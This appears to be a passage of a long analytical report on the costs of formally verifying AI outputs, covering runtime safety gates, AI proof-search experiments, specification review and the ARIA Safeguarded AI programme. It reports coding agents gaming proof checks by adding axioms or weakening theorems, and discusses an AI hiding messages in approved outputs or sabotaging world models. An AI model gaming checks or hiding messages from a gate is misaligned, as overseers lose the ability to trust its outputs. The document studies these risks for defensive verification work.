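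The module can also interfere less than a cautious backup would. In a scenario with four aircraft, the neural networks steered them 5,342 feet apart, while the module let them pass 1,600 feet apart, which kept them closer to their intended routes.

This design replaces the one-time proof in classical Simplex with a larger check at every step. For seven robots with small uncertainties, the check took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop, about 150 to 200 times as long as a Cedar decision. The aircraft simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, a single processor can simulate about seven seconds ahead for all 15 aircraft in the two seconds between decisions. When a check takes too long, the module uses its stored plan, so a slow check reduces performance but not safety.

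*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a supporter of the approach, cites black-box Simplex to answer the objection that proofs are feasible only over short periods. It says the gate need only confirm, over as few as two time steps, that the backup controller can still recover. This better describes the classical Simplex design, where someone has already proved which states are recoverable. In the black-box version, each check has to follow the plan all the way to a safe end.

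Not every system has a safe state to fall back on. A car can stop, and Mehmood and colleagues have their aircraft fly in circles until people can intervene, but a hospital has no comparable safe state for a patient. The checks also depend on the model used in the simulation. If the car needs 60 metres to stop on an icy road but the model assumes a shorter distance, the module will approve a plan that makes the car hit the wall.

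### Rules about outputs and rules about harm

How much work a check takes depends more on how closely its rules track the harm than on how many rules there are. A hospital could write a maximum dose for each drug in Cedar and check every treatment plan in microseconds, but a permitted dose of the wrong drug would pass. A rule against drugs on the patient's allergy list would be just as quick and would work if the list were complete. Checking a plan against a written clinical guideline would require something like Amazon's service, which takes seconds and relies on an unproved translation. To guarantee that a plan won't harm a particular patient, the hospital would need a world model of that patient's body, and writing one is a far larger task than proving a gate.

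Simple rules can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. One of AWS's example rules permits refunds under $500, so an agent could issue ten refunds of $499 to the same customer without breaking it. Cedar stores nothing between decisions, which helps make it fast and easy to analyse, so the company would have to supply a running total with each request and write a rule that limits it. A verified gate can keep its own count, as PocketFlow's does to limit steps, but it tracks only the quantities its designers thought to include.

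The battery example is unusually favourable because the rule matches the harm almost exactly, since a charge outside the safe range damages the battery. An order to cut a gas plant's output can stay within every limit on the plant and still overload a power line elsewhere. To prevent this, a gate must run a model of the grid for each order, as the decision module does for the aircraft. The company would still avoid searching for a proof for each order, but only if the model runs fast enough to cover all the weather and demand it is supposed to allow for.

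## Experiments: what AI proof search costs per program

If no program can test an output directly, a strict gate needs a proof of it, which an AI must search for. The battery example used an invented price of 48 cents per search. In experiments from 2026, the actual average cost ranged from under a cent for a competition mathematics problem to about $73 for a program that runs on a graphics chip. These figures cover charges for using AI models, but not salaries or the computers that check the proofs.

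### Short programs in Lean

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCo-Prover, a system that tries to find proofs about Lean programs as cheaply as possible. It keeps a list of statements left to prove, and a language model chooses which to work on and what to do next. The language model can run Lean's own automation, which is free, have a model write a proof, propose a helper lemma, or work out why an attempt failed. It also sets how much reasoning each step may use. Lean checks every result, and CoCo-Prover never repeats a step that Lean has accepted.

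Yao and colleagues allowed up to $30 and five hours for each small task. The table gives the results with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Terra. CLEVER, VERINA and AlgoVeri consist of short functions with specifications, while NTP4VC consists of single statements that verification tools generated from existing programs.

| Benchmark | Solved | Cost of the solved tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
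| CLEVER | 161 of 161 | $100.20 | $0.62 |
| VERINA | 189 of 189 | $245.40 | $1.30 |
| AlgoVeri | 69 of 77 | $74.60 | $1.08 |
| NTP4VC | 268 of 300 | $241.30 | $0.90 |

These totals leave out failed tasks. CLEVER and VERINA had no failures, but the totals for AlgoVeri and NTP4VC could be much higher with failures included. If each of the eight failures on AlgoVeri used its full $30, the cost was $4.56 per proof. The same calculation for NTP4VC gives $4.48.

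CoCo-Prover did much worse on Vero, a benchmark of entire Lean libraries, each with many theorems to prove. It solved 23 of 43 tasks, with limits of $60 and eight hours per task. If each of the 20 failures used the full $60, they added about $52 to the average cost per success.

The price also depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all 189 VERINA tasks at 42 cents each, while Gemini-3.5-Flash solved 186 at $2.89 each.

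One CLEVER task shows why a proof about a trivial program can cost dollars. The program lists the numbers from 0 to n with spaces between them, so for n = 3 it returns "0 1 2 3". The specification says that splitting the text at the spaces must give n + 1 pieces, each with the right number. This is obvious to a person, but a proof needs the fact that joining pieces with spaces and then splitting at the spaces returns the same pieces, as long as none of them contains a space. Lean's library had this fact only for lists, not for text. CoCo-Prover used nine helper lemmas to prove it, reasoning down to the individual bytes of the text. The full proof has 191 lines, took 47 minutes and cost $2.36.

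Three other systems tried the same task with the same model. OpenAI's Codex found a similar proof for $8.67, 77 percent of which went on rereading its own growing transcript. A prover called Humanize cost $10.74, mostly for eight failed rounds. In one round it proved an important part of the argument but did not save it, so later rounds had to start over. Ax-Prover-Base cost $5.48 and found no proof. The cost of a search, s in the formula, therefore depends heavily on the software around the model. This task is an extreme case, however. On the CLEVER tasks that both CoCo-Prover and a given rival solved, CoCo-Prover was between 10 and 31 percent cheaper.

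With Gemini, CoCo-Prover solved the CLEVER tasks for an average of $1.46 each, but the most expensive one cost about $13. An operator who limited spending on each task to twice the average would reject some outputs that could be proved with a higher limit.

Yao and colleagues also had to guard against cheating. When a problem was hard, the coding agents often added the desired conclusion as an axiom or weakened the theorem. Lean accepts such files, although they prove nothing useful. The researchers therefore counted a proof only if it left the theorem unchanged and depended on no new axioms, and they then had another AI model review it. A gate would need at least the mechanical checks for changed theorems and new axioms, because an AI system under pressure to get its outputs approved has the same incentive to cheat.

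These prices don't include the work of deciding what to prove, because every task came with a specification. For CLEVER and AlgoVeri, Yao and colleagues also had another model write the programs beforehand, then checked the programs by hand.

### The price of one more success

In mathematics, proofs can cost far less. *VERITAS* proved 212 of 244 competition theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 for $1.44, or 0.7 cents per proof, including the cost of failed attempts. With GPT-6 Luna, it proved 202 for $2.25, or 1.1 cents per proof.

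The system first asks the model for five complete proofs of each theorem. With Haiku, this solved 175 theorems at 0.4 cents each. For the remaining theorems, the system keeps the steps that Lean accepted and asks the model to continue from there.

For example, one theorem says that a number above 10 that is both a square and a cube must be at least 64. The model assumed the number is below 64 and tried to show that its cube root is below 4. All five attempts failed at that step because Lean's automatic arithmetic couldn't confirm it. *VERITAS* kept the valid steps before it. The model then proved the bound by cubing, because a root of 4 or more would make the number at least 64. This second stage solved 37 more theorems at 2.1 cents each, five times the cost of the first stage. 32 theorems remained unproved.

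A CLEVER proof with GPT-5.6-Terra costs about ninety times as much as one of these. Much of the gap arises because Terra costs 25 to 30 times as much per token as Haiku. Yao and colleagues point out that a competition theorem uses concepts from an existing library, which includes many proved facts about them, while a proof about a program starts from definitions that the program introduces. This difference probably explains the rest of the gap. Grid orders and treatment plans would also introduce their own definitions, so program proofs are the better guide to what proofs about them would cost.

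*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) tests another way to save money, training a small model for one kind of proof. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 6.9 million short Rust programs with proofs, all written by AI, and on 4,557 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working through proof tasks. They compared it with Sonnet on 560 tasks from six verified Rust systems, none of which had supplied training records. Each model wrote 100 candidate proofs per task. If all failed, it could make up to 500 repair attempts.

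| Model and method | Tasks proved | Cost per task | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no repairs | 39% | $0.17 | $0.44 |
| Small model, with repairs | 49% | $0.61 | $1.24 |
| Sonnet 4.5, no repairs | 46% | $8.04 | $17 |
| Sonnet 4.5, with repairs | 54% | $39.24 | $73 |

The last column is the cost per task divided by the share proved, an average that understates the cost of the final successes. The repairs raised Sonnet's success rate by 8 percentage points and added $31.20 to the cost of every task, so each additional proof cost about $390, compared with about $4.40 for the small model. An operator who wants a gate to refuse fewer safe outputs has to pay this marginal cost rather than the average.

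The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sonnet. The researchers counted 47 tasks as failures for both models because the tasks were too long for the small model. Sonnet also worked without a coding agent's tools, and making a hundred independent attempts is a wasteful way to use an expensive model. Sonnet cost the most on a set of programs that manage servers in a data centre, averaging $104 per task.

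The small model's prices exclude the cost of producing its training data and training it. That cost belongs in G, as it would for the small models that Avni and colleagues want regulators to publish.

These dollar figures could soon be out of date. Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in this experiment, thirty times the price of Haiku 5.5 in *VERITAS*. At Haiku's prices, the same number of tokens would cost $1.31 per task instead of $39.24, though Haiku might complete fewer proofs. Prices can also depend on the time of day, since DeepSeek charges half price outside peak hours.

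### A proof for every GPU kernel

A GPU kernel is a short program that runs on a graphics chip, for example to multiply two matrices, and is unrelated to an operating-system kernel. AI agents now write GPU kernels faster than experts can check them. The usual check is to compare a kernel's results with those of a reference program on sample inputs. The system described in *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) accepts a kernel only with a Lean proof that it computes the same function as the reference for every input. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to requiring a proof of each AI output.

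Tests can easily miss some errors in GPU kernels. A kernel runs as thousands of threads at once. To multiply matrices, the threads copy a block of numbers into shared memory, read from it, and then copy in the next block. Between reading and copying, they need an instruction that makes each thread wait for the others. Without it, a fast thread may overwrite a number that a slow one has not read yet. On a given chip, the slow threads may always happen to read their numbers in time, so the kernel passes every test.

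LARK begins by proving that no thread writes to a memory location that another thread uses between the same two points where threads wait for each other. If a necessary waiting instruction is missing, this proof fails, and LARK can identify two threads that conflict and the memory location involved. An AI agent then divides the kernel into segments and proves that the divided version behaves like the original. Finally, agents prove that the segments together compute the same function as the reference, and Lean checks all of the proofs.

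All of this relies on a mathematical model of the GPU and its instructions, which Zhang and colleagues wrote once and compared with real chips on random inputs. The comparison showed that one definition gave e<sup>x</sup> for an instruction that computes 2<sup>x</sup>. Adding support for CUDA, a language for Nvidia's chips, took up to 39 person-days. This work is part of G, and the proofs of all later CUDA kernels rely on it.

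Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 12 basic kernels in each of three languages: PTX and CUDA for Nvidia chips, and HIP for AMD chips. Every model got the same kernels, so the costs below don't include writing them.

| Model | Proved in PTX | Proved in CUDA | Proved in HIP | Spending ceiling per kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | $100 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | $75 |
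| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | $50 |

For PTX and CUDA kernels, GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per kernel proved, including failed runs. DeepSeek cost $39 per kernel proved, but it proved only the three simplest kernels in each language. A model can therefore have a low cost per proof because it proves only easy kernels.

Even the easy cases took a lot of computation. One of the kernels, ReLU, only replaces the negative numbers in a list with zero. GLM 5.3 processed 119 million input tokens to prove the PTX version and 45 million to prove the CUDA version, or roughly $19 and $7 at the model's average price. Most of these tokens came from resending the same conversation to the model at every turn.

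For the basic kernels, the two equivalence proofs used 95 to 99 percent of the tokens in a typical run. Most of the remaining tokens went to diagnosing failed attempts. Search therefore accounts for almost the entire cost of an attempt, as assumed in the battery example.

In a typical run, Lean also spent 18 to 60 minutes checking the smaller models' attempts, not counting the time the models took to write them. No person has to work on each kernel, and in that sense Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that verification now keeps pace with generation is fair. But a company whose agents produced a new kernel every minute would need dozens of these runs in parallel, and would still have to wait for each kernel's proof.

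LARK also rejected correct kernels. No model proved the kernel for depthwise convolution, an operation common in image processing, in any of the three languages. In PTX and CUDA, the analysis of the failures found that the proof was too hard for the models and found no fault in the kernel. GLM 5.3 used 617 million input tokens on the PTX version, more than on any PTX kernel it proved. A company that insisted on a proof would have to pay for that failed search and then run the reference program, which is safe but slow. On average, the verified PTX kernels ran about 5.5 times as fast as their references.

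Stronger models needed less computation. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five of the harder PTX kernels that combine several operations, under spending limits of $100 to $200, and processed an average of 107 million input tokens. GLM 5.3 proved one of the five. With Opus, Lean took up only 6 to 8 minutes of the time.

Within each model, the tokens needed for a successful proof grew roughly in proportion to the length of the program. This is more encouraging than the square rule from the seL4 records, but the two aren't directly comparable because the seL4 rule uses the size of the statement rather than the program. The trend also leaves out LARK's failures, and the PTX and CUDA kernels that no model could prove correct were hard because many threads had to cooperate over a long series of steps.

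LARK rejected all 42 kernels that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately broken by making a single change to each. They also tried it on ten kernels from widely used software for running language models. It proved nine, but at least eight of these first needed small changes that affected what they computed, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. It rejected the tenth, which contained a real collision between threads, in which one thread reads a location while another writes to it. The program then discards the value, so the collision never affects a result. Whether this rejection was a useful discovery or a false alarm depends on whether the operator wants to rule out all such collisions or only those that cause wrong answers.

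The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't cover rounding or overflow, which matter because these kernels use 16-bit numbers. Zhang and colleagues rely on tests to check for these. The GPU model also has unlimited memory, so a kernel with a proof could still write outside the memory the host program set aside for it.

LARK proves one AI output at a time, but each output is a program that the owner can run repeatedly. If a kernel runs a million times, a $73 proof costs less than a hundredth of a cent per run, while the same proof for an action that happens once would cost the full $73. The proof covers all input values but only the array sizes fixed by the task, so the owner can reuse it only while those sizes stay the same.

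### Proofs from large existing projects

Other researchers have tested AI on the proofs of large verified systems, including seL4. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, such as ones with 1.7 or 7 billion parameters, to suggest the next step of an Isabelle proof. Their system builds a tree of partial proofs and always continues from the most promising one. It discards any branch for which Isabelle's tools find a counterexample, and it calls Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic prover, if the search runs out of steps to try.

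The system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. Earlier language models fine-tuned for seL4 had proved 88 of 1,077 test theorems. GPT-4 had proved 20 percent of an easier set, in which nearly 40 percent of the theorems have one-line proofs.

General models can still fail at such proofs. He and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a theorem stating that the kernel leaves no dangling pointers when it swaps two capabilities. The human proof takes three short steps. Both models recognised the setting but failed because they misused seL4's specialised proof commands or cited lemmas that don't exist. This is only one example, and newer models have since appeared.

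In a test of people and AI working together, the system reduced the experts' proof-writing effort by 79.8 percent on average. The same reduction would cut the 11 person-years spent on the original seL4 proof to a little over two, which is far too low an estimate for a new kernel. The models learned from finished seL4 proofs and received theorems that people had already stated correctly. A new project would have no finished proofs of its own to learn from and would have to find its invariants, which took most of the effort in the first stage of the seL4 proof.

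Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, went further with a simpler method. Their system, Aria, gives the coding agent Claude Code the name of a lemma to prove, without prescribing a method. Coq checks the proof. If it fails, Aria returns the error message and the agent tries again, up to 30 attempts in all. Aria also blocks the usual ways to cheat, such as adding an axiom, leaving a gap in the proof or deleting a lemma.

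With Claude Opus 4.7 and no human help, Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. One such lemma can take an expert hours or days. Aria also proved, again without human help, 217 lemmas about Rust's standard library and all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages, of which earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

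Proving 4,257 lemmas would cost about $2,600 at the average price of a CLEVER proof, or about $311,000 at LARK's $73 each. An Iris lemma doesn't closely resemble either task, so this range is only a rough guide, but even the upper end is less than the cost of three person-years on seL4.

A more serious concern is that Claude may well have seen the proofs in training, because the Iris project is more than ten years old and its proofs are public. If so, part of Aria's success could be recall, which would not help with a new program.

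There is some evidence against pure recall. Aria also proved 72 lemmas that volunteers had not yet transferred from the Coq version of Iris to a new version in Lean, so Claude had no Lean proofs of them to copy. It could still have known the original Coq proofs, and translating an argument is easier than inventing one. The seL4 example is also evidence against pure recall, since that proof was public too and neither Gemini nor GPT-5.1 could reproduce it. LARK is better evidence that AI can prove new things, because the kernels and the model of the GPU were both new.

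Aria's task was also easier because experts had already divided the very large body of Iris theory into thousands of lemmas, arranged so that each proof could use earlier results. Aria didn't have to choose this division, and such choices are what make splitting a proof useful, as in the earlier example with two halves of length 20. CoCo-Prover does propose its own intermediate lemmas, but it failed on almost half of the libraries in Vero.

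### Whether small or large proofs gain more

AI lowers the cost of both small and large proofs. Codex's repair of the garbage collector's proof and Claude Code's work on Axon each covered a whole program and took only weeks. So it would be a mistake to compare the cost of an AI proof for each output with the cost of seL4's human-written proof.

Proving each output would become more competitive with proving the software once if small proofs were getting cheaper faster than large ones. The experiments give mixed evidence on whether they are. AI did become reliable on small proofs first, since CoCo-Prover solved every task on CLEVER and VERINA but only 23 of 43 on Vero.

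When a large proof succeeds, however, it can be cheaper for its size. One Vero task was a small library that handles intervals of whole numbers, with 56 theorems to prove. CoCo-Prover proved them all for about $19, or 34 cents per theorem, compared with 62 cents for the average CLEVER function. It used 55 lemmas, many of them for several theorems. For instance, it proved once that sorting a list of intervals doesn't change which numbers they cover, and could then reuse that fact. Codex, which had the same model but not CoCo-Prover's system for sharing lemmas, proved only 5 of the 56 theorems. Proofs of separate outputs get this advantage only if they can also share lemmas, as the proofs for the battery commands could.

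## Programme records and expert argument: who writes the specification and the world model

CoCo-Prover's tasks came with specifications, and LARK's kernels came with reference programs and a model of the GPU. An operator who wants to prove an AI system's outputs also needs a specification and a world model, and cheaper proof search doesn't supply them. If one of each serves every output, their cost belongs in G, and the cost per output falls as the number of outputs grows. If each output needs its own, the operator pays for them every time, however cheap the proofs become.

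### One rule for many programs

The no-crash proofs that Anthropic published in October 2026 show how many programs a shared specification can cover. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work built on fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to see whether it fails. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. They address whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. All of them rely on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

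In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, Smith (2026) reports proofs totalling about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Yet the property they prove can be stated in one sentence, and nobody had to ask the libraries' users what they wanted.

A program can finish without an error and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a shop asks an AI system for a program that removes duplicate customers from a mailing list. The specification can require the new list to contain every customer from the old one exactly once, and nobody else. But that doesn't settle whether J. Smith and John Smith at the same address are one customer. Only the shop can answer that, and it will have to answer different questions for its next program.

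Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so a proof that the software never crashes would miss most of them.

Let c be the cost of writing and reviewing a specification for one output. Proving each output then costs an extra c/R per use, ignoring requests that never get a proof. If a reviewer who earns $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each specification, c is $25, or about 40 times the average cost of a CLEVER proof with GPT-5.6-Terra. If proof search were free, the total would fall only from $25.62 to $25. The shop can easily afford $25 for a program it runs every night for years. But if each of the battery fleet's billion commands needed its own 15-minute review, the company would need about 125,000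 full-time reviewers.

This problem doesn't arise with the batteries, because every command falls under the same rule. The hospital can also use some rules for all patients, such as a maximum dose for each drug. Other requirements depend on the patient, so someone has to ask each patient questions such as whether they would accept months of nausea for a slightly better chance of survival.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

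AI can write specifications as well as proofs, but there is little good data on how often its specifications are wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from plain language into formal language score high on syntax and low on meaning, but it gives no overall error rate. The empty rule in Moon and Varshney's experiment and the outdated assumption in CertiGC both passed a proof checker, but two cases are too few to give a rate. The closest available figure is from Amazon's checks on written answers, which had 10 wrong approvals out of 179, but it combines mistakes in the rules with mistakes in translating the answers.

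The website Left to Solve is a much larger and messier experiment in mathematics. It lists 45,232 open problems and invites people to use AI agents to solve them. By 1 December 2026, news coverage was repeating its count of 2,616 solved problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that thousands of machine-accepted submissions still need adjudication and that many already count as answers to the wrong question. Their proofs may be valid, but each problem needs its own formal statement, and any of those statements could contain a mistake. A mistake in a shared specification would undermine every proof that relies on it, but people can justify spending weeks looking for it.

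The reviewer also has to know the subject. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to prove a recent theorem about financial markets in Isabelle. Claude wrote over 100,000 lines in three weeks, while Traytel mostly encouraged it to keep going. Traytel develops AI tools for Isabelle but admits to being "quite clueless" about financial mathematics, and the theorem's statement is complex. Isabelle can confirm that the proof is valid, but someone who understands both the formal statement and the original has to confirm that they match. A hospital would likewise need reviewers who know both medicine and formal logic.

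*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the AI also wrote the formal model. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They write for a company that sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in that conclusion, though the trouble at Left to Solve supports it.

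There seem to be no published measurements of how long people take to review AI-written specifications. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes one person who used a fleet of AI agents to build a verified system, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, in five weeks. Five weeks is therefore a rough upper limit on that project's reviewing time, far less than the person-years spent on seL4. But the person was a formal-methods specialist, and the paper does not claim that others would get the same result. The project also produced a system that people can run repeatedly, so it is little guide to how long it would take to review a new specification for every answer.

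### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (August 2024) argues that finding proofs was never the hardest part of formal verification. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with theorem proving but expects it to help much less with modelling and specification. A proof is about a system of symbols, so it applies to a power grid or a human body only as far as the symbols match the real thing.

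One of the essay's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that software bugs would not cause the lander to fail. They did not prove anything about the descent itself or the effects of a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, and notes that about half of the missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

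The gap is wider in biology. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating it in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need data about the body. Google researchers spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology needed to a thousand years of progress.

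Dickson concludes that people may at best obtain guarantees about "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time". Even those guarantees would require continuous inspections, because a proof about a design doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design.

Inspections and data are recurring costs, even when every output shares a specification and a world model. For a battery, the data is one reading of its charge. For a patient, it may include blood tests and a scan before each plan, and the scan costs the same even if proofs become cheaper.

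Dickson's biological example assumes a very ambitious guarantee. A reader noted in a comment on the essay that advocates had also proposed narrower ones, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Comparing a sequence with a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating a body, but it misses any pathogen that isn't on the list, including the novel viruses that most concern Dickson here.

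### Reuse, caution and renewal

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper and now directs ARIA's programme, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that developers can reuse a world model and a safety specification for successive AI systems, which spreads the expense over time.

This is right for a power grid. The lines and power stations don't change when the operator replaces its AI system, so the old model of them still works. But reuse across AI systems is different from reuse across outputs. The shop still has to decide what counts as a duplicate customer, even with a better AI system, and the grid operator has to revise its model whenever somebody builds a new line.

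Ammann responds to the demand for exact models by arguing that correct bounds are enough. A model doesn't have to predict that a component will reach 43.7 degrees if it can correctly establish that the temperature will stay below 50. For viruses, she suggests checking every protein that a virus's genes encode against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This greatly weakens Dickson's argument from the number of cells, because modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane is far easier than simulating a body for years.

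Ammann acknowledges that her cautious test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. She therefore adds a stage in which researchers look for an antibody against each potentially dangerous protein and refuse to synthesise a fragment only if they can't find one. This stage is meant to avoid a low p, but it greatly increases G.

Someone also has to show that a cautious model is correct. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber hitting the ball was the hardest part to model, and three extra simulated springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most humans. She notes that nobody certified a limit on the simulation's error. The robot is therefore good evidence that a simple model can be useful, but not that people can guarantee that such a model is cautious. The virus test is limited too, because it covers only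 infection. Dickson points out that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert it directly into a cell.

Ammann points to black-box Simplex and also argues that operators can renew guarantees that hold only briefly. Renewal turns a one-time cost into a repeated one. A controller approved for a day at a time needs 365 proofs a year, and one approved for an hour at a time needs 8,760. At LARK's $73 per proof, the proofs would cost about $27,000 or $640,000 a year, amounts a grid operator might well pay.

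The larger difficulty is that a new proof from the same world model doesn't improve the odds that the guarantee holds in reality. Under the earlier bound, the world model is wrong with a probability of at most one in ten thousand per step, so a proof that covers 100 steps holds in reality with a probability of at least 99 percent. For 100 such proofs in a row, the probability that all of them hold is at least 37 percent, the same bound as for one proof that covers all 10,000 steps.

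Renewal helps only if it uses new information each time. Fresh measurements might make the model more accurate. A monitor might detect when the real grid departs from the model's predictions and switch to a backup controller before damage occurs, which Ammann also recommends. The recurring cost then includes sensors and sometimes a person to work out why the model was wrong.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives another reason not to assume that a series of short guarantees amounts to a long one. Runtime monitoring was the only approach in the survey with demonstrated production use, and its guarantees cover one step or a short period. In one study of AI agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead them to complete the task safely.

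One of Ammann's safeguards would make specifications harder to write. A very capable AI system might hide a harmful message in an output that passes every check, for example through its choice among several safe plans. She proposes also proving that no other output meets the specification, so that the AI system can only give that output or decline. Many battery commands keep the charge between 10 and 90, so the company would need a much tighter rule, perhaps "the smallest change that meets demand", and an extra proof for each command.

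Ammann expects AI to help people write models faster by suggesting edits and finding surprising consequences. She wants people to keep reviewing the models, because if AI wrote them alone, its mistakes or deliberate sabotage would end up in them.

Ammann and Dickson disagree less than their exchange first suggests. Ammann thinks the approach is unsuited to chatbots, because natural language is too open, and best suited to fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Dickson expects verification to keep improving software and even to supply real-time proofs about the approximate world models in cars and drones. They still disagree about whether such a proof about a physical system should be called a "guarantee".

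### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme was supposed to test that on real systems. In its original description, ARIA hoped that the gatekeeper would bring AI the kind of guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. A 2025 call offered £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning work. The call described a secure facility where contained frontier AI would produce narrower AI applications with safety guarantees in their contexts of use. So even under the original plan, many of the products would have been reusable, but each new context would have needed a specification and a world model.

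The programme also paid for work that makes later models easier to write. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes theory teams that were to define common languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Modellers also need to know how the process they are modelling works. To learn how medicines get from a factory to a pharmacy, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, according to Ammann's programme page. The team built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and also used its research to pick promising applications. Other manufacturers should be able to reuse much of this work, but the knowledge needed for a world model is often in people's heads.

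ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work in late 2025. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann attributes the decision to frontier AI progressing faster than ARIA had expected, and reports that the £18 million went to tools instead. ARIA then dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications, months after the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) had announced nine teams in that area. ARIA let the existing projects continue to their scheduled end.

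The programme page gives the fading prospect of an international agreement on gatekeepers as one reason for the change. Another is that ARIA's original plan assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA now regards this as false. The plan had been to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service.

None of these reasons is that the modelling proved too hard, so the change of direction doesn't show that Dickson was right. But the programme will now produce less evidence about physical systems, where he and Ammann disagree. The new focus is cybersecurity, where world models are easier to write. In the May 2026 call for proposals, Ammann argues that an attack over a network can only exploit code running on hardware, and that people can in principle describe all of its possible behaviour. Doing so still takes work, because manufacturers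 typically specify a processor's behaviour in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that come to light when two implementations behave differently.

In the new thesis, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, and the call's budget reflects this. It sets aside £2–3 million of £20 million for an independent "red team" to attack the verified systems, because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may leave out real attacks. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. These are plans, so they don't show how many mistakes there will be.

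Staff remain a large part of the cost. Each building team typically has two to four members and gets £2.5–3.5 million, including up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. The programme has room for about seven cycles, so computing would cost roughly £1.4 million at most. According to the call, most of the rest is expected to pay for staff.

One suggested target is the software that decides which devices on a private network can reach one another. The proof would establish that only authorised devices can connect, even after changes to keys or access rules, but it would assume that the company issues identities correctly. The red team might look for ways to break that assumption. For example, an attacker who persuades an employee to register the wrong laptop could get onto the network without violating the theorem.

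By December 2026, ARIA had chosen eight projects to share £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first projects were due to start in September under the terms of the call, and ARIA has not yet reported any results. ARIA requires the teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to count the mistakes in them.

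## Worked estimates: carrying the historical figures over to guaranteed-safe AI

At the $400 per line given in *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, seL4's 8,700 lines cost $3.48 million. Spread over a billion uses, that would be about 0.35 cents per use. This figure can't be used as the cost of proving every AI output, because it divides the cost of one proof among many uses, while each output would need its own proof.

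That calculation assumes that one proof covers all billion uses and that nobody changes the program. Ten changes as expensive as reply capabilities, at $139,000 each, would raise the cost per use to only 0.49 cents. The assumption about reuse matters far more, because a proof that covered only one use would still cost $3.48 million.

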